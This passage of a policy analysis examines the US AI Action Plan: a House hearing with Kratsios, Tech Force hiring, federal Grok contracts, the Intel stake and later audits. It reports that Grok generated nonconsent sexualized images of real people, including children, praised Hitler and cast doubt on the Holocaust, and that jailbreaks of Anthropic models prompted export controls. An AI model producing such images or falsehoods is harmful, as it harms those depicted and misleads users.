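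Kratsios gave no figure for progress toward the goal of a million apprenticeships. He also cited that goal when Bonamici asked what support schools and other institutions would get so that the plan's training programs did not become an "unfunded mandate", though an apprenticeship goal does not fund a school's teachers or equipment.

### Bills from both parties

Several members wanted Congress to do more on AI education. Vince Fong, a California Republican, promoted his NSF AI Education Act, which would fund college scholarships and create up to eight regional AI centers at community colleges and technical schools. Rivas had introduced the AI for All Act, which would require a national strategy for AI literacy. Kennedy was working with a Democrat on a bill to support science and technology teachers who want to work in rural areas.

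Kratsios was friendly to all three but did not endorse their bills. He told Kennedy that the task force was trying to help teachers and parents as well as students. When Fong asked about rural students, Kratsios named two NSF programs that began before the Action Plan. One supports technician training at two-year colleges, and the other pays for hands-on learning in new technologies for people of any background.

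Kratsios urged Congress to keep supporting these programs with legislation and money. This was good advice but awkward coming from him, because the president had proposed cuts to NSF.

### Bonamici's objections and the missing research hub

The Action Plan asks the Labor Department, the Education Department and NSF to make AI skills a priority in their education and workforce funding. Bonamici said, "We can't lead in AI by building faster and training slower." She found the request "a bit baffling" because the administration was trying to shut down the Education Department. She said it was also cutting education research and money for teachers' professional development.

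She asked how dismantling the department would affect the plan. Kratsios replied that the president had shown how important education was to him by creating the task force before the plan was due. Kratsios did not mention the department's future.

Closing the department would not necessarily end its grants, since another agency could run them, but the transfer could cause delays and experienced staff might leave. The research cuts Bonamici described are harder to reconcile with what Kratsios had told Rivas, that he hoped to work with Congress to identify the education programs with the biggest impact and make them law. Identifying those programs requires education researchers to compare students who took part with similar students who did not.

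The AI Workforce Research Hub has a similar problem. Kratsios did not recognize this Labor Department project when Bonamici asked about it. Under the plan, the hub would study AI's effect on jobs and prepare for different scenarios. At the hearing, Begich asked whether AI was "replacing the purpose of work as we know it", and Laura Friedman, a California Democrat, expected it to be devastating for much of the workforce. Kratsios told Begich that AI was "empowering for an American worker", but he had earlier told Rivas that the administration was designing rapid retraining for workers who lost their jobs to AI.

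Good data on who is losing work would help show how much retraining the country needs and who needs it. The Wilson Center's August account of the Labor Department's work on AI does not mention the hub.

### How the Tech Force works

The government also needs AI skills in its own workforce. In December 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central personnel agency, launched the US Tech Force to recruit engineers, data scientists and technology managers. OPM linked the program to the Action Plan in its announcement and named 29 partner companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir.

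Kratsios told Subramanyam that the companies' involvement made the program unique, because they would let employees serve in government and guarantee them a job when they returned. The job guarantee applies to only a small part of the program. Most recruits are early-career technologists who take two-year federal jobs, then try to stay in government or look for work elsewhere. The people on leave from companies are mainly managers, and OPM was seeking more than 100 of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). The companies also offer the early-career recruits training and mentoring, as Defense One (2025) reported.

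OPM assesses the early-career applicants and puts those who qualify on shared lists that any participating agency can hire from, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for 'Tech Force' federal hiring initiative* (2025). This should save time, because agencies do not each have to advertise the same job and screen the same people. But each agency still has to choose someone, complete a background check and onboard the new hire.

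The 2026 figures below come from Kratsios's testimony and two FedScoop reports, *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) and *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026).

| Date | Stage | People |
|---|---|---|
| January | Expressed interest | More than 35,000 |
| Mid-April | On lists sent to agencies | More than 700 |
| Late May | Hired, including those not yet at work | About 200 |
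| Late May | At work | About 10 |
| June | At work | About 60 |
| 17 November | At work | About 500 |

The goal for the first group was 1,000 people. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in November that the program was "going really well", and a spokesperson said it would reach the goal.

The 35,000 expressions of interest that Kratsios called "incredible" were a poor guide to hiring, because expressing interest takes little effort. But a shortage of candidates does not seem to have been the main problem. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies in June that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available, including candidates from at least one other program. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, a federal cloud security program, wrote in a post that the legal preference for veterans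 had made hiring difficult. The administration temporarily put him on leave over the post.

But Kupor's Tech Force compares well with earlier programs. Biden's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in a year, and the last group of the U.S. Digital Corps had 70 fellows, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. Within a year of its launch, the Tech Force had twice as many people at work as the Talent Surge had hired.

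Keeping them may be harder, since their jobs last two years. A new House bill would give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*).

### Company stock and conflicts of interest

Managers who take leave from technology companies to work in government raise a legal problem, because these companies pay their staff partly in stock and federal law forbids outside pay for government work. Suppose a company promised a manager 1,200 shares in December 2024, to be handed over in equal quarterly parts over three years. The manager would get 100 shares a quarter, normally only while still employed by the company. During a year's leave in government, the manager would receive 400 shares.

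The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that a Tech Force engineer can generally keep company shares because the company awarded them for earlier private work, not for government service. The opinion assumes that the engineer takes no part in any matter affecting the company. OPM had told the department that Tech Force members would work on separate technology projects and not make policy.

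Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that the conflict of interest law, which the opinion discusses only briefly, is "where the danger is". Painter has a strong point, because one purpose of the Tech Force is to bring AI into government. An engineer on leave from Nvidia can easily stay out of a decision to buy Nvidia chips, but would find it much harder to avoid every decision that increases the government's use of AI, many of which could help Nvidia.

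OPM's case for the arrangement is also reasonable. Few experienced engineers would join the government if they had to give up stock they had already worked for as well as take a pay cut. In late May, the first manager was about to start, at OPM itself, and at least 15 more were waiting for a placement.

### Dismissals at NIST and NSF

Subramanyam asked how Kratsios could reconcile recruiting for the Tech Force with "the firings of technologists" elsewhere in government. Subramanyam said NIST had fired more than 400 employees and NSF had lost over a third of its staff. Kratsios called recruitment and dismissals "separate issues". He said he was not familiar with the firings at NIST, but defended the administration's review of how agencies were organized as "very appropriate".

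Subramanyam gave no source for his figures, and they do not measure the same thing. An agency's staff losses include people who retire or resign as well as those it fires, and the administration had offered employees incentives to leave. Kratsios did not dispute either number.

Government-wide figures support Subramanyam's broader point. FedScoop reported in May, using OPM data, that the government had lost more than 16,500 information technology workers since Trump took office. Nextgov/FCW reported that over 20,000 technologists were pushed out in 2025, perhaps counting a broader range of jobs. The 500 Tech Force engineers at work in November equal about 3% of the smaller figure, and the goal of 1,000 would equal about 6%.

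Kratsios was right that an agency can need new skills and still have too many employees. The hiring and the dismissals may also concern different jobs, since a young software engineer can't replace a NIST physicist. But both affect the government's reputation as an employer. As Subramanyam suggested, an engineer deciding whether to move to Washington will notice how the government treated the last group of technologists. The dismissals also make the Action Plan harder to carry out if they removed people from the agencies it relies on for AI standards and research.

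### Chinese students and American research money

McCormick was also concerned that American universities were training China's future AI experts. He said there were 250,000 Chinese students in the country and asked what to do about competitors "that we're basically educating here and sending back there". Kratsios answered that OSTP would emphasize giving federal research money to American scientists with Americans in their labs. He said his office would make sure that "we're funding American students" when agencies invited applications for funding.

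McKenzie reported that it was unclear whether he meant new citizenship requirements, and that OSTP did not respond to a request for comment before publication. The Wilson Center's August audit describes no such requirements, but this is only weak evidence that none followed, because the audit covers the Action Plan's recommendations and the plan does not address immigration.

A strict rule could easily backfire. Most Chinese students who earn science doctorates in the United States have historically stayed for years afterward, so many of the people the rule excluded would otherwise have worked for American companies and universities. American laboratories also depend heavily on foreign graduate students, and professors who could not pay them from federal grants might not find enough qualified Americans, at least at first.

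Webster asked about a narrower approach, the China Initiative. This Justice Department program from Trump's first term pursued economic espionage and undisclosed ties to China. Kratsios said that ending it under Biden had "certainly" been damaging, and that the Defense Department had issued new research security guidance a few days before the hearing. Security reviews can look at what a particular researcher has access to and who else pays them. A citizenship rule would exclude a student with no undisclosed ties to China, but would do nothing about an American secretly working for China.

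## Federal use of Grok and government stakes in companies

Democrats at the January hearing complained that the administration's dealings with particular companies contradicted its principles. It had promised to buy only truthful and neutral AI, but had allowed federal agencies to use Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had also acquired shares in Intel and several mining companies, although its Action Plan favored free markets. Kratsios answered the questions about Grok mainly by pointing to existing rules and did not respond to the complaint about shares.

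### Grok for 42 cents

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, announced its agreement with xAI on 25 September 2025, after delays that FedScoop linked to controversies at the company. Under GSA's published terms (2025), any federal agency could use two Grok models for 42 cents until March 2027, with help from xAI engineers. OpenAI was charging agencies $1 a year for ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025).

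If 100 agencies signed up, xAI would receive $42. The company could earn more later, because the agreement lets agencies upgrade to subscriptions with higher usage limits and stronger security. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, said in Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) that companies want federal employees to reach the point where they "can't imagine doing their jobs without generative AI".

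Few agencies took much interest in Grok at first. Reuters examined the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses and found more than 400 entries that named a vendor. Only three involved Grok or xAI, while 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models. The inventory has gaps, and it covers only the first few months of the agreement.

It also leaves out the Pentagon, where xAI stands to make much more money. In July 2025 the Defense Department chose xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to develop AI for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The xAI deal is worth $200 million. Days before Kratsios testified, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would also be added to GenAI.mil, the military's hub for using AI models on unclassified work.

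### The January scandal and the questions to Kratsios

In early January 2026, users of Musk's social network X used Grok to produce thousands of sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. The company responded by restricting image generation to paying subscribers, and Lofgren told the hearing that this had turned the abuse into a source of revenue. On the day of the hearing, Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, according to Engadget's *California is investigating Grok over AI-generated CSAM and nonconsensual deepfakes* (2026).

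Lofgren asked Kratsios whether he had helped arrange the GSA agreement, whether it was still active, and whether he had tried to suspend agencies' access to Grok. She also asked whether he had briefed Trump or contacted the Justice Department and other agencies. According to Lima-Strong's transcript, Kratsios replied that he was not involved in GSA's purchases and that Grok was not an issue he was "personally involved with in any way". He said misuse of AI called for accountability but not necessarily "blanket restrictions", and that federal employees who misused a government AI tool should lose their positions.

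Kratsios may well have had no part in the purchase, but Lofgren had also asked what he did after the scandal broke, and he could have answered that. His promise to punish federal employees did not address her complaint about a company that let the public make these images. Lofgren's claim that taxpayers were "paying Elon Musk" made little sense for a deal priced at 42 cents per agency, though it fairly described the Pentagon contract.

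Friedman raised Grok's behavior in July 2025, when the chatbot praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X soon after Musk announced that he had improved it. She said Musk had every right to put his ideology into his product, but she objected to embedding it in federal agencies. She asked Kratsios to commit to ending partnerships with AI companies that "flagrantly violate basic decency" or break the law. He said agencies had to follow the budget office's policy on language models, and again promised to hold employees accountable.

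Haridopolos spoke next and defended Musk. He said Musk's Starlink satellites were helping Iranians get information, and that this also helped Jews because Iran's government had long been their enemy. He credited Musk's company SpaceX with making the United States first in space again. He did not discuss whether Grok gives accurate answers.

### The safeguards Kratsios cited

Kratsios referred Lofgren to an April 2025 memo by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), set rules for agencies' own use of AI. The policy Kratsios mentioned to Friedman, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), came out in December and explained how to carry out the "Preventing Woke AI" order. Kratsios also cited the Take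 It Down Act.

| Safeguard | Main requirements | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 memo | Agencies test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, provide human oversight and appeals, and stop using it if they cannot control the risks | Exempts national security systems and some small pilots; agencies can grant waivers |
| December 2025 memo | New orders for language models include terms on truth-seeking and neutrality | Exempts national security systems; agencies change existing contracts only where "practicable"; expires after two years unless OMB extends it |
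| Take It Down Act | Bans publishing intimate images of real people without consent, including AI fakes; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Covers publishing and hosting, not whether a model can make the images |

The April memo's strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. A model that decides who receives disability benefits would qualify. According to Reuters, two agencies used Grok for first drafts and social media posts, so the strictest requirements probably did not apply to these uses.

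The December memo applies to language models regardless of their use. Truth-seeking means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritizes historical accuracy and indicates uncertainty. Neutrality means developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can also request the results of bias tests and the standing instructions that shape the model's answers.

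The Take It Down Act gives victims a way to get images removed, but it does not regulate what the government buys. Its removal requirement took effect in May 2026, four months after Kratsios cited the law as a guardrail.

### Whether the rules could have excluded Grok

The December memo gave agencies good grounds to question Grok's antisemitic output. In 2025, Grok's output cast doubt on how many Jews died in the Holocaust, which fails the test of historical accuracy. Its posts on X would not prove that the government version had the same fault, since xAI could give that version different instructions. But an agency could ask its own version the same questions and request the instructions from xAI. If the answers violated the principles and xAI refused to fix them, the agency could end the contract.

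The consumer group Public Citizen argued in October 2025 that OMB's rules already barred Grok. Its strongest argument concerned truth-seeking. It also relied on the April memo's instruction to stop using AI with uncontrollable risks, but that instruction applies to high-impact uses.

The rules are much weaker on sexualized images, because a fake image of this kind is neither a wrong answer to a factual question nor a partisan judgment. An agency can ask a vendor what its content filters block, but the December memo sets no minimum standard for them. Neither memo applies when an agency assesses an AI product because its provider is a target of law enforcement. Investigators can therefore examine Grok under other rules, but this exclusion does not require purchasing officials to drop a company under investigation.

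Kratsios did not mention ordinary contracting law, which goes further. Federal officials are supposed to award contracts only to companies with a satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics, and they can suspend or bar companies for serious misconduct. The government can also usually end a contract for its own convenience. GSA could therefore have dropped xAI for what Grok did on X, though no rule automatically required it to.

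By May 2026 the administration had blacklisted another supplier, Anthropic, whose Claude models appeared in 26 of the inventory's entries, Reuters reported. Agencies can also choose another product. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that xAI lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs in April because Grok had not met the department's requirements.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticized the December memo for giving existing contracts a "free pass". Hickok's organization had joined a coalition that warned OMB about Grok. The memo does leave a gap, but it is somewhat narrower than "free pass" suggests, because the new terms apply to any order an agency places after 11 December 2025. An agency that first ordered Grok in 2026 should have included those terms, even though GSA had negotiated the price earlier.

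The administration's enforcement is harder to defend. Kratsios told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that isn't truth-seeking were "pretty harsh". In March 2026, Hickok wrote that the administration had still not imposed any. In July, Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026) asked for any final decisions OMB had made about Grok, which suggests OMB had not published any.

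### Lofgren's inquiry and the regulators

Two days after the hearing, Lofgren and 11 other Democrats on the committee wrote to Musk to demand an explanation. By then, X had changed its policy to stop Grok from creating such images on the platform, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* (2026), but the Democrats saw no indication that the change covered the separate Grok app. The news outlet NOTUS noted multiple reports that users could easily get around the restrictions.

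Lofgren told NOTUS that she had invited every Republican on the committee to sign, and none did. Obernolte was reluctant to make developers train models not to produce sexualized images of people. "Where would you draw the line there?" he asked, arguing that a good model has to produce realistic content and that the user's intent mattered more. A company can stop its model from undressing strangers in photographs without making its other images less realistic, though the line can be hard to draw for art or medicine.

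Some Republicans outside the committee took a harder line. María Elvira Salazar of Florida joined two Democrats in asking the Justice Department to investigate, according to *Dean, Klobuchar, and Salazar Demand DOJ Investigation*, from Congresswoman Madeleine Dean's office. All three had helped write the Take It Down Act. The Nebraska Examiner reported that Don Bacon of Nebraska had signed a letter to Musk about Grok's antisemitic posts in 2025.

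The day before the hearing, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over these images. Roll Call reported that victims could sue X and other platforms, but NOTUS reported that the bill covers people who make and distribute the images and does not address AI developers, which would include xAI.

States and foreign governments moved faster than Washington:

- California's attorney general opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop, according to the California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026).
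- A bipartisan group of 35 state attorneys general urged the company to do more, as described in National Law Review's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026).
- Malaysia and Indonesia moved to block Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened a formal inquiry.
- Ireland's data protection regulator began investigating whether X had used Europeans' personal data unlawfully, according to eWeek's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk Over Grok's Sexualized AI Deepfakes*.

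In April, xAI executive Wifredo Fernández (2026) told Republican Senator Chuck Grassley that the company had "zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation". In August, the Justice Department backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools.

Lofgren could not force Musk to answer, because members of the minority cannot issue subpoenas.

### Grok in government after the scandal

The Pentagon went ahead with Grok despite objections from Congress. In February, senators wrote to Hegseth to ask what limits he had placed on AI (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). In March, Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his decision to give Grok access to classified systems, reportedly over concerns from the National Security Agency and GSA (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). In May, xAI became one of seven companies to deploy AI on the department's classified networks.

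The launch on GenAI.mil took longer. *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* (Jamison, 2026) reported in September that the platform had added a government version of Grok, cleared to handle sensitive unclassified information. OMB's neutrality rules do not bind national security systems, so none of this means that Grok violated them at the Pentagon.

The 42-cent agreement for civilian agencies runs until March 2027, and its replacement could resemble OpenAI's new deal. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA agreed in September to pay for ChatGPT according to how much agencies use it. On similar terms, xAI would earn little unless agencies used Grok much more, and agencies would have a financial reason to compare it with its rivals.

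### The Intel stake and the charge of socialism

Lofgren also objected to the government becoming a shareholder in companies. In her written statement, she said it owned nearly 10% of Intel, held shares in rare-earth mining companies and was negotiating with quantum computing companies. She called this "socialism on the part of the Trump Administration" and asked how it differed from Chinese state capitalism. Kratsios did not reply, and no other member asked him about it.

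When the administration announced the Intel deal in August 2025, Commerce Secretary Lutnick argued that taxpayers should receive shares for money that the Biden administration had planned to give away. Intel also matters for national security because it is the only American company that both designs and manufactures advanced processors in the United States. The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or $20.47 each. Intel was trading at almost $25 on the day of the announcement, so the stake was worth nearly $2 billion more than the government paid.

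Most of the money came from grants that Intel had won under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act but had not yet received. Lutnick's argument has some force, because a grant does not normally give taxpayers a share of a company's success. But the earlier grants had conditions that let the government recover money or share in unexpectedly high profits. The new deal dropped those conditions for the $2.2 billion Intel had already received, so the government gained shares but gave up some of its power to make Intel meet its commitments.

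The case for the mining stakes rests on China's control of rare earths, which manufacturers need for powerful magnets. Chinese producers can lower prices until a new American mine fails, so private investors hesitate to fund one. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which runs a mine in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The guarantee protects the company against price cuts, and the stock gives taxpayers a share of the profits if the guarantee works.

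"Socialism" is too strong a word for a 10% stake in Intel. The government has no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. In China, by contrast, the ruling party appoints the heads of major state companies and has committees inside many private ones. Lofgren also overstated how new the American deals were when she said the government had bought shares only during wars or economic crises. The government owned a fifth of the First Bank of the United States, founded in 1791, and bought stock in canal companies in the 1820s.

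Her comparison with the Action Plan's free-market language is more persuasive. The government now owns part of Intel while it also sets tariffs on chips, licenses their export and buys them for the military. An official who makes those decisions has a reason to favor Intel over its competitor AMD, in which the government has no stake. Companies may also find it hard to refuse such a deal. Two weeks before Intel agreed to sell the shares, Trump publicly demanded that its chief executive resign.

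The disagreement crosses party lines. Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, also called the Intel purchase a step toward socialism, while Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist senator, supported it.

In May 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the administration would award $2 billion to quantum computing companies and take shares in them, much as Lofgren had said in January. These investments are riskier than the one in Intel, which already sells billions of dollars' worth of chips. Quantum companies are pursuing different designs, and nobody yet knows which will work best. Spreading the money among them would reduce the risk of backing the wrong design, but it would also make the government a part owner of competing companies.

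## Outside counts of the plan's progress since the hearing

Kratsios told Congress in January 2026 what the administration had started, but he did not say how many of the plan's recommendations agencies had completed. Seven months later, the Wilson Center published the fullest outside count. It found that by 27 August, agencies had completed a public output for only seven of 103 recommendations, though they had partly implemented another 54.

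The plan had also become a less reliable guide to policy by then. The administration had responded to stronger models by restricting an American AI product, a step the plan had not proposed, and two advisers who had shaped the administration's AI agenda had left their jobs.

### The Wilson Center's four categories

| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public administrative output completed | 7 | 7% |
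| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The Wilson Center concluded that the administration had made "significant progress" and that a majority of the recommendations had advanced, even under a strict standard that required public proof. That majority includes the 54 partly implemented recommendations in the second row. Only seven recommendations (7%) were completed, and all seven are administrative outputs rather than results outside the agency.

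The article does not define the four categories. "Partially implemented" presumably means that an agency had finished some of what the plan asked for, and "in progress" that it had started but finished nothing. Choosing between the two takes judgment, so another auditor might well put several recommendations in the other category.

Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, was more explicit when it tracked President Biden's 2023 AI order. It marked a requirement as "implemented" only if it found enough public evidence of full implementation apart from the White House's own fact sheet. It used "in progress" for partial completion, unclear progress and requirements with no end date. Many of the Wilson Center's 54 would probably be "in progress" under those rules.

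### Access to computing power as an example

The plan recommends giving start-ups and academics better access to large amounts of computing power, partly through the National Science Foundation's National AI Research Resource pilot and partly by improving the financial market for computing.

In a spot market, a university laboratory could buy 1,000 hours of chip time at today's price. In a forward market, it could agree now on a price for hours it will need next spring. Either could suit a small buyer better than the long contracts that large cloud companies often require.

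The Wilson Center checked the public evidence on both parts. The foundation reported that the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, with resources from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. But the Wilson Center found no federal spot, forward or similar market. In August, Nvidia and six financial institutions had announced plans for platforms to finance computing equipment, but these were private projects that still needed final agreements.

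The article does not label this mixture, but "partially implemented" would be the natural label. The pilot began in 2024, and the figures do not separate the researchers it supported before the plan from those it supported afterward. Comparing the two periods would better show what the plan changed.

### What an audit of public evidence can miss

The 33 unverifiable recommendations could include work that agencies never started, work they did without announcing it, and classified work. For example, the plan calls for more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. An agency doing this work would have good reason to keep it secret, so an outside auditor could not tell whether it was being done.

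Agencies could therefore have made some progress on anywhere from 70 of the 103 recommendations (68%), if they had done nothing on any of the 33, to all 103, if they had at least started work on all 33.

Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for some of the gaps. One of the few tasks the plan assigned directly to OSTP, Kratsios's office, was to bring together companies that make synthetic DNA so they could share information about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers. The Wilson Center found no such arrangement. It also found no government-wide rules, with the enforcement the plan requested, to replace the 2024 rules on screening DNA orders. Officials could keep some details confidential, but an industry-wide system would be hard to hide.

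Another limitation is that every recommendation counts equally, so a meeting that CAISI must hold twice a year has the same weight as stabilizing the national electric grid. An administration could therefore improve its score quickly by finishing the easy items first.

### Why the totals differ

In November 2025, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission counted "nearly a hundred" federal actions in the plan. The usual figure elsewhere is "more than 90", which appears in a roundup from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory and in GovCIO Media's one-year review. The Wilson Center's total is 103, and counting by agency can give 125 to 150.

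These totals can all be right because they count different things. Under one item in the plan, the Federal Trade Commission is to review both investigations begun under Biden and its own past orders and settlements, which is one recommendation but two tasks. Under another, four agencies are to make AI skills a priority in their funding. That item counts once in a list of policies and four times in a list of each agency's duties.

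The choice of total makes little difference to the share completed, since seven is 7% of 103 and 8% of 90. Splitting recommendations can matter more. If an auditor counted the research pilot and the financial market for computing separately, one partly implemented recommendation would become two, one well advanced and the other with almost no progress.

The CSET (2025) tracker lists who is responsible for each provision, who supports them and what type of action the plan requires. A congressional aide could use it to find out which agency to question, but it was not designed to measure whether that agency had completed its work. CSET last updated the data on 6 November 2025, two months before the hearing.

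### More documents than results

The Wilson Center found the most progress where a department "can satisfy a recommendation by issuing an administrative artifact", such as guidance or a call for proposals. It found less progress where a recommendation depended on construction, money from Congress, sustained coordination between agencies, or agreement with companies and foreign governments.

The General Services Administration (GSA) had set up several ways for federal agencies to buy or try commercial AI models, which the Wilson Center considered one of the clearest outputs under the innovation pillar. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

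Some programs had gone beyond publishing documents. The Pentagon said in June that its GenAI.mil platform had passed 1.5 million active users, GovCIO Media reported. That figure shows the platform is being used, but it doesn't measure how much time the platform saves or how accurate its answers are. The National Science Foundation had also announced a $400 million network of laboratories that researchers can program remotely, with at least $20 million coming from philanthropists. The network will count as delivered once researchers are running experiments on it.

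The count is now somewhat out of date. Commerce named its first export packages in November, which would probably improve the status of at least one recommendation.

### Regular reports and permanent laws

The Wilson Center suggested that Congress require a regular public report on all 103 recommendations. It wanted the next review to look for trained workers, better purchasing, faster permits, data centers operating on federal land, and financed export deals. The request is modest, since Kratsios's office already coordinates the plan and presumably needs most of this information for its own work.

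Britain set a precedent by publishing detailed progress on every action in its own AI plan. Its government released the *AI Opportunities Action Plan dashboard* (2026) on 29 January 2026, two weeks after Kratsios testified. According to the law firm CMS (2026), the government reported that it had met 38 of 50 commitments in the first year. That is a much higher share than the American 7%, but the British government was assessing its own progress, and the two plans contain different commitments. The dashboard's main advantage is that critics can dispute the government's claims about each action.

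Ryan Nabil (2026) of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, which generally favors limited government, wanted Congress to go further. In *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, a letter for the hearing record, Nabil argued that the plan relies on institutions "that only Congress can establish". Nabil called coordination through OSTP "inherently fragile" because the office has no regulatory authority, a small budget and little protection from changes in leadership.

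Nabil recommended using the renewal of the National AI Initiative Act for this. The renewed act would give federal AI programs lasting authority, funding and reporting duties. It would separate research and testing from enforcement, and let agencies run regulatory sandboxes with narrow exemptions and fixed end dates. Nabil also argued that Congress should not displace state rules until it has federal standards to replace them, which was close to the Democrats' position at the hearing.

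Nabil was right about the fragility, as the changes in the administration's AI leadership soon showed. A statute would not make a badly run program work, though, and a detailed one could quickly become outdated.

### Security measures for stronger models

According to accounts the Wilson Center cites, Anthropic's leaders told the White House in March 2026 that the company's new system, sold as Mythos and Fable, was an "unstoppable weapon". The administration was mainly concerned about cyberattacks, because a model that finds software flaws quickly can help criminals exploit them as well as help banks fix them.

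Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Drafts had set 90 days, according to *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026). This early access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Thirty days may be enough for a bank to update a website, but replacing old software in a power station can take much longer.

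The order also gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritize defending national security computer systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another provision creates a voluntary clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators work together to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

Less than two weeks after Trump signed this largely voluntary order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic. The Wilson Center describes them as a temporary limit on access for people who are not "US persons", imposed after Anthropic's partners reported jailbreaks. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the dispute led to the takedown of Fable and Mythos. It described the controls as effectively a licensing regime that could later extend to other developers.

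The plan's export controls cover chips and chipmaking equipment, not foreign customers' use of an American model. The plan calls for the rest of the world to adopt American AI. An emergency limit was defensible if the jailbreaks were as serious as the partners believed, but it departed sharply from Kratsios's January warning against regulating "hypothetical harms".

Trump also issued two national security presidential memoranda (NSPMs), which are instructions to defense and intelligence agencies. According to the Wilson Center, NSPM-11 directs agencies to get advanced models faster, plan for high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies. NSPM-12 covers cloud security and the management of cyber risks in national security systems. The Wilson Center considered the memoranda, together with CAISI's evaluations, the strongest public evidence that the administration was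 carrying out the plan's national security recommendations.

In July, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had "veered" from the plan and added to market uncertainty. This fairly describes the controls on Anthropic, but it fits the memoranda and the voluntary tests less well, because the plan had called for secure computing and the evaluation of frontier models.

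The administration finalized its voluntary framework for those tests in August but had not made it public by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Commerce Department had already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October, Curi reported. Companies presumably know what the tests require, but outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are without seeing the framework.

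### New people in charge

David Sacks was the first of the three officials who wrote the plan to leave his White House role, departing early in 2026 to co-chair the president's science advisory council. Sriram Krishnan, another adviser who shaped the plan, intended to leave at the end of June and start an outside AI policy institution, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

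Axios's list of the people who had taken over by mid-June included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, but not Kratsios. The list is one outlet's judgment, based partly on unnamed sources, but it fits the public record. Lutnick had signed the letter that set off the Anthropic dispute, and Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent.

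On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton as the White House's AI czar and head of the new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, had become director of national intelligence two months earlier. The other members Trump named were Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael of the Pentagon, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The group reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

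Clayton's appointment suggests that the president now treats AI more as a security matter. In September, Clayton called AI a "national security issue" but opposed a pause in development. The job is broader than intelligence, since the group also deals with consumers, religious organizations and AI companies. Its members disagree about oversight, which Bessent and Wiles have privately encouraged to some degree, while Michael is wary of rules that could slow development or reduce competition, according to Curi.

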